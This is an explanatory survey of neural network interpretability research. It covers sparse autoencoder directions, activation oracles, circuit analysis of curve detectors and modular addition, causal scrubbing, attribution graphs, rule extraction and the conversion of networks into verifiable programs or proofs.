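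Templeton and colleagues improved their description of another direction by testing it. The direction responded to the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python code. They considered that it might detect only mistakes in Python, but it also responded to similar mistakes in two other programming languages. It responded to division by zero, which isn't a typing error, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general detector of typing errors. They settled on "errors in code", although they did not claim that it detects all such errors. When they increased its activity on correct code, Claude predicted an error message, and when they made the activity strongly negative on faulty code, Claude predicted the output of the corrected code.

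Templeton and colleagues chose these examples partly because they were easy to interpret. They also compared random samples of 100 directions and 100 units, using automatic descriptions and predictions, and the directions scored higher on average. This supports using directions rather than units, but it doesn't show that a typical direction's description is as reliable as the one for the bridge.

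Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, used public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1, a smaller language model whose weights are also public, to test how far the success extends. They could extract directions and change the output with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. Directions with similar themes were hard to tell apart. They also observed strange activations, including the one in the title. "Coffee" and "coffins" share their first four letters but are unrelated in meaning, so a reader could not predict this activation from a description such as "mentions of coffee".

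Ronge and colleagues point out that automatic descriptions come only from the texts that activate a direction. Researchers then check the description by changing the direction's activity. This check is weaker if it works only at certain strengths, because a researcher can adjust the strength until the output fits the description. A fairer test would fix one strength in advance and use it for many directions.

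Their results don't show that the description of the Golden Gate Bridge direction is wrong. They studied a different model with different autoencoders and assumed that their findings would be similar in Claude. But the results are a good reason not to trust a new description just because other descriptions have passed careful tests. A dictionary has millions of directions, and few will ever be studied as closely as the Golden Gate Bridge direction was.

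### Asking a model about its own activity

A newer approach feeds internal activity to a language model and asks what it represents. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, tried this with Gemma 3 and InternVL3, which combine an image network with a language model. They give the image network a blank white picture and add a direction d from a sparse autoencoder to its activity z at every position:

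z′ = z + αd

Here α sets the strength of the change. The next step is to prompt the language model to describe the picture. If d represents branches, the model should describe branches even though the picture is blank.

They compared these descriptions with ones that the same language model wrote after seeing the five photographs that activated the direction most, and with a combination of the two methods. To score a description, they had an image generator draw pictures of what it described. The AUC is the chance that one of these pictures activates the direction more than a random photograph does. They also had another model mark the described thing in strongly activating photographs, and calculated its IoU with the area where the direction was active. The table gives the results when the original photographs came with heatmaps of the direction's activity:

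| Source of the description | Gemma 3: AUC | Gemma 3: IoU | InternVL3: AUC | InternVL3: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank picture with added direction | 0.675 | 0.211 | 0.655 | 0.220 |
| Top photographs | 0.791 | 0.198 | 0.775 | 0.201 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.203 | 0.833 | 0.203 |

Descriptions from random directions did much worse on every measure, so the model's answers reflect the particular direction. Larger language models also gave better descriptions.

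The blank picture avoids mistakes caused by context. For one direction, the photographs led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the blank picture led to one of thin branches with dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 directions on which the two methods differed most. In InternVL3, 125 of these were described as background using the blank picture but as an animal using the photographs with heatmaps. Combining the methods reduced this number only to 117. Covering everything outside the active area reduced it to 19, even without the added direction.

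A description that is too broad lowers the AUC more than one that is too narrow. If a direction detects dogs and the description is "animals", many of the generated pictures will not activate it. If the description is "golden retrievers", nearly all the pictures will activate it, and the AUC will be high even though the description leaves out most dogs. The random photographs also make the test easier, since few are likely to resemble what the direction detects. An AUC of 0.838 is therefore compatible with a description that is much too narrow.

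Adding a direction to a network's activations and prompting the network to describe its input shows what the direction causes. Researchers still need to show the network images to find out what activates the direction, which may be different.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of four language models on about a million examples to answer questions about the original models' activity. Each copy, called an activation oracle, receives activity from the original model and a question in ordinary language, then writes an answer. Researchers have to train a separate probe for each property, but they can ask an oracle about any property. Karvonen and colleagues also applied the oracles, without retraining them, to versions of the original models that had received further training.

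An oracle can answer fluently even when it has read little from the activity. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, and cites work that found about half of free-text answers too generic to check. It also describes a method of asking the same question several times and keeping only answers that agree often enough. This reduces invented answers, but a mistake that the oracle makes every time will still pass.

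An oracle can also miss information that is there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in a model's activity and an oracle being able to describe it. If an oracle doesn't mention pedestrians, the model may still represent them. Training a probe for pedestrians on the same activity would help show whether the information is missing or the oracle failed to read it.

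A positive answer from the oracle also needs testing. Researchers could train a known fact into a model and check whether the oracle reports it. They could also give the oracle activity from an unrelated text and ask the same question. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the wording of the question. To test a description of a feature, they can run Huang and colleagues' tests on new inputs, then change the activity and see whether the output changes accordingly. These tests apply whether the description came from a person, a formula search or the model itself.

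Models may also be unable to report much of what they compute. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for identifying the representations that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, which the paper calls the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places the J-space in a band of Claude's intermediate layers. Hugging Face's guide to the method, *J-Space*, applies it to a small example on an open model.

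Anthropic, which makes Claude, says the model uses the J-space flexibly. Once "France" is active there, Claude can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. But most of what Claude does, including producing fluent sentences and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space. When Anthropic's researchers prevented Claude from using it, the model still held normal conversations but lost more complex abilities.

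If a model also can't report most of how it recognizes images, it might reliably identify pedestrians without being able to report which properties of the image it used. Similarly, professional chick sexers can reliably tell male chicks from female ones but often can't explain how.

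## What has circuit analysis made explicit?

A description such as "days of the week" identifies what a feature responds to, but not how the network computes that feature. The computation is in the weights. To understand it, researchers look for a circuit, a set of features and the weighted connections between them that together carry out a computation. If they understand a circuit well enough, they should be able to write the same computation themselves and do without the learned version.

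### Reading the weights

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compares a network to a program whose variables nobody has named. A weight between two units means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what the units respond to, so researchers work that out before they read the weights.

In a convolutional network, the connection from an earlier unit to a later one is a small grid of weights, one for each position. Activity at a position with a positive weight raises the later unit's activity, and activity at a position with a negative weight lowers it. For example, the earlier unit might respond to short horizontal lines, and the connection might be a 3 × 3 grid with 2 in each position of the middle row and −1 everywhere else. One long horizontal line activates the earlier unit in the middle row only, so the later unit receives 3 × 2 = 6. A striped surface activates it in all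 nine positions, so the later unit receives 6 − 6 = 0. The weights therefore show that this connection favours a single line over a striped texture.

A reading like this predicts what will happen if someone edits the network. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to an animal's head and neck facing right. When Olah's team removed it, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

### What the curve detectors respond to

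In the most thorough study of this kind, *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) claim that ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1 each respond to curves in a particular orientation, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. They tested the claim with several methods, because each has weaknesses that another can make up for.

Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even with an objective that favoured varied images. One unit, 3b:379, is active in 11% of cases. In photographs from across its whole range, curves like the one in the synthetic image activated it most strongly, and curves that were too flat or slightly rotated activated it more weakly. Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation gave the most negative values before the ReLU. Many of the top photographs showed clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have called the unit a clock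 detector.

Cammarata also sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. His labels separated cleanly by activation, with curves activating the unit most strongly. But strong activations are so rare that most of the images he would call curves probably activate the unit weakly or not at all. The team therefore weighted each activation by its size instead of reporting precision and recall, and found that curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

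They attribute much of the rest to faint curves that Cammarata had missed. To show this, they drew the earlier features that had contributed to the unit's activity, and faint curves appeared. But the drawing would also contain a curve if the earlier units had misfired, so it doesn't prove that the curves were real. How often the unit misses real curves in photographs therefore remains uncertain.

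Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem because the person drawing one knows its exact angle and radius. Simple drawings raised the units' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs. The units responded to a wide range of radii but only a narrow range of orientations. The team also drew sharp angles, which activated a unit when one of the two lines lay along the curve it responds to most strongly. The response grew as the team rounded off the corner, so the unit responds more strongly to curves than to other shapes with the right orientation.

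The drawings also revealed faults. Barely perceptible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The units also respond to small lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The team has several possible explanations for this but doesn't favour any of them.

When Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs, one unit's activity faded as the next one's rose, but the ten units leave gaps between some orientations. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same layers and found more curve detectors, which fill most of these gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) instead groups several directions into a block, and a single block covers every orientation. This suggests that the network represents a continuous angle, and that a list of separate detectors is a rather clumsy way to describe it.

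### Rewriting the curve detectors by hand

The units in 3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Olah and colleagues looked at the 5 × 5 grids of weights that connect the simpler curve detectors to the full ones. When two detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights themselves form a curve, with small or negative weights around it. When they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. In simplified form, the activity of the detector for orientation θ is

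a(θ) = ReLU(b + Σ W(θ, φ, p) u(φ, p))

Here u(φ, p) is the activity of the earlier detector for orientation φ at position p, and W is its weight. W is positive where a small curve of orientation φ at p would fit along the large curve, and negative where it would run the opposite way.

The same pattern repeats for every θ, but rotated, so someone who understands one detector understands roughly how all of them work. The whole circuit has about 50,000 weights, and symmetries of this kind reduce what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50. The circuit starts with filters that respond to edges in the pixels, combines these into lines, and combines lines into simple curves and then full curves.

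Olah used this account to write a small Python program that sets the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. He worked out the weights from his understanding of the circuit, without copying them from InceptionV1. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares these handmade replacements with the original units on drawn curves, and their responses are similar across a range of radii and orientations.

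The replacement lacks the original's tolerance for different colours and textures. Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights in the original, and leaving such weights out may partly explain the loss of tolerance. The two sets of units agree on clean drawings, but this doesn't show how closely they would agree on photographs, where most curves are faint or broken.

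Even so, this is the closest anyone has come to rewriting a learned visual feature from an explicit description. The program is a specification in code that takes pixels and returns an activation, and a person can explain why its main weights have the signs they do. The work took months, though the team had expected to understand the curve detectors in a week.

The result may carry over to other networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a curve feature in a vision transformer, a very different kind of network, back to line detectors, much as in InceptionV1. Circuit analysis can also find features that nobody had thought to name. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These units help to locate the edge of an object against a blurred background.

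### Adding numbers on a circle

The clearest example of a circuit comes from arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. A transformer is a network that uses attention to move information between the items in its input. Trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, the model learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

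The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock. With P numbers and a whole number k, let w = 2πk/P. The network represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b likewise. It then combines them using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

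which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

Adding 10 + 3 on an ordinary clock is an example with P = 12 and k = 1. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is the position of 1 o'clock. The answer 1 scores 1, the answer 2 scores 0.87, and the answer 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

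With 113 numbers on the circle, the number after the correct one would score 0.998, almost a tie. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from several circles with different values of k. Nanda and colleagues found that it used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2.

They checked this account against the network in several ways. Sums of these cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. They could read the sine and cosine of each sum from the hidden layer's activity, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output clearly harmed performance, while removing all the others reduced the network's loss (its measure of error) by 70%.

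That improvement is good evidence that the network uses the five frequencies to produce its answers. It also means the description isn't perfectly faithful, because it leaves out the rest of the network's computation, which makes its performance slightly worse.

The account also helped explain grokking, in which the network's accuracy on new pairs stayed low for thousands of rounds of training and then rose suddenly. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and saw the circuit forming well before the jump.

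### The same task with another algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that networks trained on this task can use different methods, even when their numbers also lie on circles. It calls the method above the Clock. The Clock has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, which attention makes possible. A similar network trained with its attention held constant used a different method, which the paper calls the Pizza.

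The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3 on the clock, this is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15 degrees, half the angle of the correct answer. The score for each answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

so the Pizza gives the correct answer here a score of only 0.26, where the Clock gives it 1. For 1 and 7, which lie opposite each other, the halfway point is the centre of the clock. Every answer then scores zero, so the network needs other circles to separate them.

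This difference makes it possible to tell the two methods apart. Zhong and colleagues restricted the network without working attention to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the resulting scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three. Other networks used neither method, or ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza side by side.

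Later work has found both similarities and further differences between networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network also added numbers with trigonometric identities. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found far fewer frequencies in one-layer transformers than in simpler networks. So a circuit found in one network is a good hypothesis about another, but researchers have to test it there.

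Modular addition had a known specification before anyone trained a network to do it, and Nanda and colleagues discovered how the network gets the answer. Recognising pedestrians has no such specification, so researchers would need to learn from the circuit what the answer should depend on.

### Testing a proposed circuit

The simplest test is ablation, which removes part of a network by setting its activity to zero or to an average value. Researchers can remove the circuit to see whether the behavior depends on it, or remove everything else to see whether the circuit alone can produce the behavior.

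These two tests can give conflicting results. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that circuits for abstract concepts, on their own, did no better than random feature sets of the same size. Restoring the most active 3% to 4% of the remaining features brought the output almost back to normal, but doing the same with random sets in place of the circuits didn't help. The proposed circuits were therefore necessary but incomplete.

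Ablation tests whether a part matters, without testing what information it carries. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced a stricter test called causal scrubbing in 2022. It works as follows:

1. Researchers state what information each part of the network carries, and which parts are irrelevant.
2. They replace each part's activity with its activity on another input, chosen at random from those that agree on that information. An irrelevant part can get its activity from any input.
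3. They check whether the network still performs as well.

Suppose someone claims that a unit in a stop-sign detector carries only the information that an octagon is present. If the claim is right, replacing the unit's activity on a stop sign with its activity on a blank octagon should not make the detector worse. If the detector does get worse, the unit also carries other information, perhaps about the lettering.

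Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, uses swaps that should change the network's answer. Researchers write a small program that they think the network implements and match each of its variables to a part of the network. They then run the program on one input, but with one variable set to the value it has on another input, and make the corresponding swap in the network. The score is the share of cases in which the program and the network give the same answer.

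For example, a network that adds three numbers might first add the first two. On 1 + 2 + 3, that intermediate sum is 3, and on 4 + 5 + 6 it is 9. If researchers copy the activity that supposedly holds the 9 into the run on 1 + 2 + 3, the network should answer 12. An answer of 6 would suggest that they picked the wrong part, or that the network adds the numbers in some other way.

Both methods check intermediate steps as well as outputs, so they come closer to testing explanatory faithfulness than the earlier comparison of a rule's outputs with a network's. Their results still depend on which inputs researchers try, and more than one circuit may pass the tests.

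### Circuits in large language models

No one can read every weight in a large language model by hand. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that traces the computation for one prompt at a time and draws it as an attribution graph. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces part of the model. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder uses a small number of active directions, but it predicts the output of the model's hidden layers from their input.

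On a given prompt, the method fixes the attention pattern and adds an error term wherever the replacement gets the activity wrong. The total input to each direction is then a sum:

input = Σ (activity of an earlier direction × its weight) + errors + constant

The graph shows the largest contributions. If the described directions contribute 5 to a total of 8 and the errors contribute the other 3, the graph leaves three eighths of that step unexplained.

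In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, directions for Dallas led to directions for Texas, which combined with directions for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas directions with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result supports the graph, much as swapping the intermediate sum would in the addition example.

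Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One obstacle is the error terms, which restore the model's exact output but have no known meaning. Another is that the graphs treat the attention pattern as fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to particular words. Each graph also describes only one prompt, while a specification has to cover cases that nobody has traced.

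In November 2025, OpenAI described small language models trained on Python code with nearly all their weights forced to zero, to make them easier to interpret. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

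One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. In the circuit for this task, one unit detects quotation marks of any kind and another distinguishes single from double. Attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. A person can read this as the rule "close with the mark that opened the text" and check each connection in the circuit that implements it.

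Such models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of equal ability. The method also produces new models rather than explaining those already in use. As with modular addition, the researchers chose tasks whose rules they already knew.

### From curves to objects

Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units in InceptionV1 quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. Units become harder to interpret soon after the curve detectors. Unit 4a:406, in the next layer, looks like a detector for upward curves with puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues describe this layer as a transition, where deciding whether a unit detects a shape or an object is a judgement call.

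Circuits for objects can still be partly readable. Olah and colleagues found a unit in a later layer that responds to cars, with positive weights for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. They also traced the detection of dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for those facing right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and a later unit responds to either orientation. We can write the last step as "left-facing head OR right-facing head", but both terms are learned features that also need definitions.

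This is Salay and Czarnecki's grounding problem again. A curve can be defined within a few layers in terms of edges, which a program can compute from pixels. The definition of a dog head depends on eyes, snouts and fur, each of which has its own circuit. Researchers can test their account of curves by drawing one at any angle and radius, but nobody has a short list of measurements from which they could draw every dog. The curve detectors also repeat one pattern at different rotations, while a snout and an ear have to be explained separately.

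Superposition makes circuits harder to interpret. In the layer after its car-detecting unit, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. If two connected units each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

Automatic pruning can find circuits for objects without naming any of their parts. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* removed connections from a network while trying to preserve its response to a category. The circuits needed a median of 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score on a measure of how well they could replace it. With about 13% left, the median peak score was 188% of the full network's, which suggests that pruning had also removed interference from other categories. Such a circuit is a useful clue to where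 the ability lies, but it is still a list of weights.

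## Can a trained network be turned into rules or code that can be checked?

Rewriting the curve detectors by hand took months. Researchers have also tried to automate the whole translation with a program that takes a trained network and returns rules or code. People could then read the result, test it and perhaps prove things about it without running the network.

### Extracting rules

In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, treated each unit as a yes-or-no condition, because the units in their trained networks were nearly always either fully on or fully off. Suppose that unit Z switches on when its weighted input exceeds 10.9. Inputs A, C and F have weights of about 6.1, and four other inputs have weights of about 1.1. The four small weights add up to only 4.4, so even together with one large weight they reach just 10.5. Any two large weights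 give 12.2. The small weights therefore never matter, and the unit reduces to

if at least 2 of {A, C, F} are true, then Z

One of Towell and Shavlik's tasks was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. Their method reduced a network of about 3,000 connections to fewer than a dozen rules, which made no more errors on new examples than the network did. They suggest that extracting the rules removed some of the network's overfitting, the quirks it had picked up from its training examples. If so, the rules gained accuracy by departing from the network, which lowers their fidelity.

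This network was easier to turn into rules because each input was a DNA letter at a known position. The hidden units also had names before training began, since the researchers had built the network from existing biological rules and used training only to improve those rules. The researchers warn that the method doesn't work on networks that start from random weights, as nearly all modern ones do.

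### Rules for photographs and X-rays

Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, extracted rules from networks that examine chest X-rays. They counted a unit in the last convolutional layer as "true" for an image if its total activity was above its average for the training images. They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the network's answer from these conditions. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as

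DH ∧ ¬IB ∧ ¬N → healthy

The letters are arbitrary labels for units. The researchers compared images that activated each unit strongly with images that activated it weakly, and interpreted the rule as requiring sharp lower corners of the lungs, a clear pear-shaped heart and no fluid around the heart and diaphragm.

They measured fidelity as the share of images on which the rules and the network agree. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), average fidelity was 97.9%. The rules classified 93.6% of the images correctly, and the network 95.4%. For COVID-19, fidelity was 99.7%, and the rules exposed a fault in the network, as with the horses and the watermark. One rule used a unit that responded to how grey the image was, which has no medical justification. The COVID-19 images came from a different collection than the healthy ones, so greyness may have helped the network tell the collections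 apart.

A method for much larger networks builds on the activation patterns that served as specifications for handwritten digits. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, applied it to ResNet50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For each class, they took the 15 units in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the class's score. They gave each unit the threshold t that maximises

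(share of the class's images with activity of at least t) + (share of other images with activity below t)

This turns every unit into a condition that is true or false for a given image. They then recorded which combinations of true and false occurred among each class's images. The rule for a class accepts any combination recorded for it, and the average class had 236 combinations.

The rules classified 71.27% of images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the network. These figures don't measure how often the rules and the network agree. If both figures come from the same images, the two could agree on anywhere from 47% to 95% of them.

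To put the conditions into words, Geng and colleagues found the part of an image where a unit was most active, covered it up and checked whether the condition became false. A person then looked at these parts in several images and named what they had in common. One result was

Nose ∧ Ears ∧ Legs ⇒ English Springer

According to Geng and colleagues, the rule that anything with a nose, ears and legs is an English springer accurately describes all 892 images of the breed, and a similar rule for garbage trucks describes 779 of 904. These figures are a form of recall, the share of images in a class that fit its rule, so they don't show whether everything that fits the rule belongs to the class. In ordinary language the springer rule is false, since other dog breeds and cats also have these parts. The units presumably respond to something more specific than "nose", and the words leave out whatever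 distinguishes this breed from others.

The names can also be unreliable. In discussing garbage trucks, the paper describes unit 1196 in one passage as responding to the surroundings, such as the road and roadside buildings, and in another as responding to the body of the truck. This may be a slip, but we can't tell from the extracted rule which description is right.

The same method gave a much clearer result for a network that identifies iris species from petal and sepal length and width. It returned measurement rules, such as a maximum petal length for one species. The inputs were already named quantities, so nobody had to interpret the network's units. But a decision tree trained directly on the measurements did about as well, so the network wasn't needed to find such rules.

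Handwritten digits are an intermediate case. Rules over a network's units classified 89.38% of test images correctly, compared with 97.64% for the network itself. The rules needed an average of over 1,600 combinations per digit. Geng and colleagues then replaced each unit with a template of pixels so that a program could apply the rules without the network, which lowered accuracy to 83.44%.

Engineers can also start from a feature they have already named. For a network that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway, they might label a few hundred images by whether the line is visible. A decision tree can then find ranges of activity that occur only when the line is visible, such as "unit 12 is above 0.4 and unit 30 is below 0.2". A solver can use these ranges in place of the words "centre line visible" when it checks a safety requirement. The rule is a form of probe, so engineers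 still have to test on new images whether the ranges indicate a visible line.

### From a network to a Python program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to recover a network's whole algorithm as code. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a hidden state as a memory:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th item, hᵢ is the hidden state after reading it, and yᵢ is the output. Both f and g are small neural networks.

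MIPS first trains networks of different sizes to find the smallest that does the task perfectly on a large test set. One can rotate or stretch the coordinates of a network's hidden state and adjust the weights to compensate, without changing any output. Training usually ends at a messy version, so MIPS looks for a simpler equivalent and rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, this simplification changed the resulting program from one full of constants such as 198 and 483 to one that stored the five numbers and returned a + b + c + d + e.

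The next step converts hidden states into whole numbers. MIPS assumes that the network behaves as a finite state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states according to a table. In a network that adds binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS treats as the four possible values of two bits. In other tasks, the states lie on an evenly spaced grid. For example, 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5.

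Once the states are whole numbers, lookup tables can replace f and g. MIPS searches for the simplest formula that reproduces each table, and inserts the formulas into a Python loop. The program for binary addition amounts to

output = carry XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

where c and d are the next bits of the two numbers, starting from the right, and XOR gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. To add 011 and 001 (3 and 1), the program first sees 1 and 1, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. It then sees 1 and 0 with a carry of 1, and again outputs 0 and carries 1. Finally, it sees two zeros and outputs the carried 1. The answer is 100, which is 4.

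This is a standard method in computer hardware, and the network had learned it from examples alone. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers. The proof covers only the program, so the network might still make mistakes on untested inputs.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not solve. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, which leaves 19 that neither solved. The comparison dates from January 2024, so it is weak evidence about current language models. It was also uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo had to infer each rule from one pair of ten-item lists, with three attempts, while the recurrent networks trained on large numbers of examples. Michaud and colleagues only wanted to know whether MIPS could solve some tasks that a language model could not.

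The researchers kept only tasks that their networks could learn perfectly, so in the remaining 30 cases MIPS failed to extract an algorithm from a network that had learned the task. It could extract binary addition but not addition in bases 3 to 7, and a running total's remainder after division by 3 but not by any number from 4 to 8. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network stored information as continuous quantities, so it wasn't a finite state machine.

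### Programs in place of attention heads

Language models are far too large for MIPS, but researchers can try to replace individual parts of them. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (June 2026), Hayes, Li and Andreas tried this with attention heads. For each token, an attention head assigns weights, adding up to 1, that determine how much information it takes from each token it can draw on. These weights form a table with one row per token.

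They recorded these tables for simple children's stories and gave a summary of each head's strongest weights to Claude Sonnet 4. Claude wrote Python functions that take a sentence and predict the whole table. To score a function, the researchers compared the real weights A with the predicted weights Â, using a version of intersection over union:

IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. Claude then revised its best program once, after being shown where it had done well and badly. The library of 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150.

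Next, the researchers tried every program in the library on every head. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the best match was a program that Claude had written for a different head. Many heads therefore follow similar patterns. For GPT-2, the average score of the best programs is 69% in the main text but 61% in the appendix.

The more demanding test ran the models with programs in place of heads, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. The models could have 30% to 40% of their heads replaced without a significant drop in their scores on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Each score came from only 200 questions, so a drop of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

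If a head contributes almost nothing, any harmless program could replace it without much effect on the model's performance, whether or not the program describes the head. As a control, Hayes and colleagues therefore also deleted the same heads. On the multiple-choice questions, the models did nearly as well with heads deleted as with heads replaced, until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Many of the best-matched heads mostly attend to the first token, a pattern that is easy to program and that the model may hardly need.

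The programs did better than deletion when the researchers replaced more heads, and in Llama-3B they kept perplexity lower at every level tested. Replacing 5% to 10% of the heads with programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. So the programs capture something that matters to the model's predictions, but the share of heads replaced overstates how much of the model they explain.

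The programs also replace only the attention weights, which determine how much a head draws from each token. The model's learned weights still determine what information the head takes from those tokens and what happens to it afterwards. Some programs can call spaCy, a software library that analyses grammar, partly with trained models of its own. A line of code that uses spaCy to find the subject of a sentence is easy to read, but its result may depend on another trained model.

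### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Replacement experiments test a description on a sample of inputs. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed the stricter test of turning an explanation of a network into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. They tried this on small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list.

Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, there are nearly 17 million inputs, and each extra number multiplies the work by 64. An explanation of how the network works can save most of this effort. Suppose the network finds the largest number in a list by attending more to larger numbers and copying whichever number it attends to. A proof can then take each possible largest number, calculate the most that smaller numbers could interfere with it,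 and check that the network still outputs the largest. If a check fails, the proof counts every list covered by that check as an error, even if the network gets most of them right. The result is therefore a lower bound on accuracy, which may be well below the true figure.

The proof also has to allow for whatever the explanation leaves out. For example, if the right answer leads by 5 points and the unexplained part of the weights can shift the scores by at most 2, the right answer still wins. But if three parts of the network each have an unexplained remainder of 2, the proof must allow for all three pushing in the wrong direction, for a total of 6, which is more than the lead. In practice the remainders would probably partly cancel out, but a proof can't rely on this without information about their structure. Gross and colleagues identify such compounding errors as a main obstacle to scaling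 up.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds on accuracy. An explanation can therefore be judged objectively by how much it shortens the proof and how much accuracy the proof guarantees. A vague explanation does badly on at least one of these measures, because the proof must either check more cases or assume the worst about the cases it doesn't check.

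Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues used this test on networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier groups had published explanations of how such networks work, but Wu's team couldn't get a useful bound from those alone. Their own, more complete explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and checking it was three times as fast as trying every input. Another team, which also included Gross, extended the approach to the hidden layer of networks that do modular addition. They found that this layer approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one for each unit.

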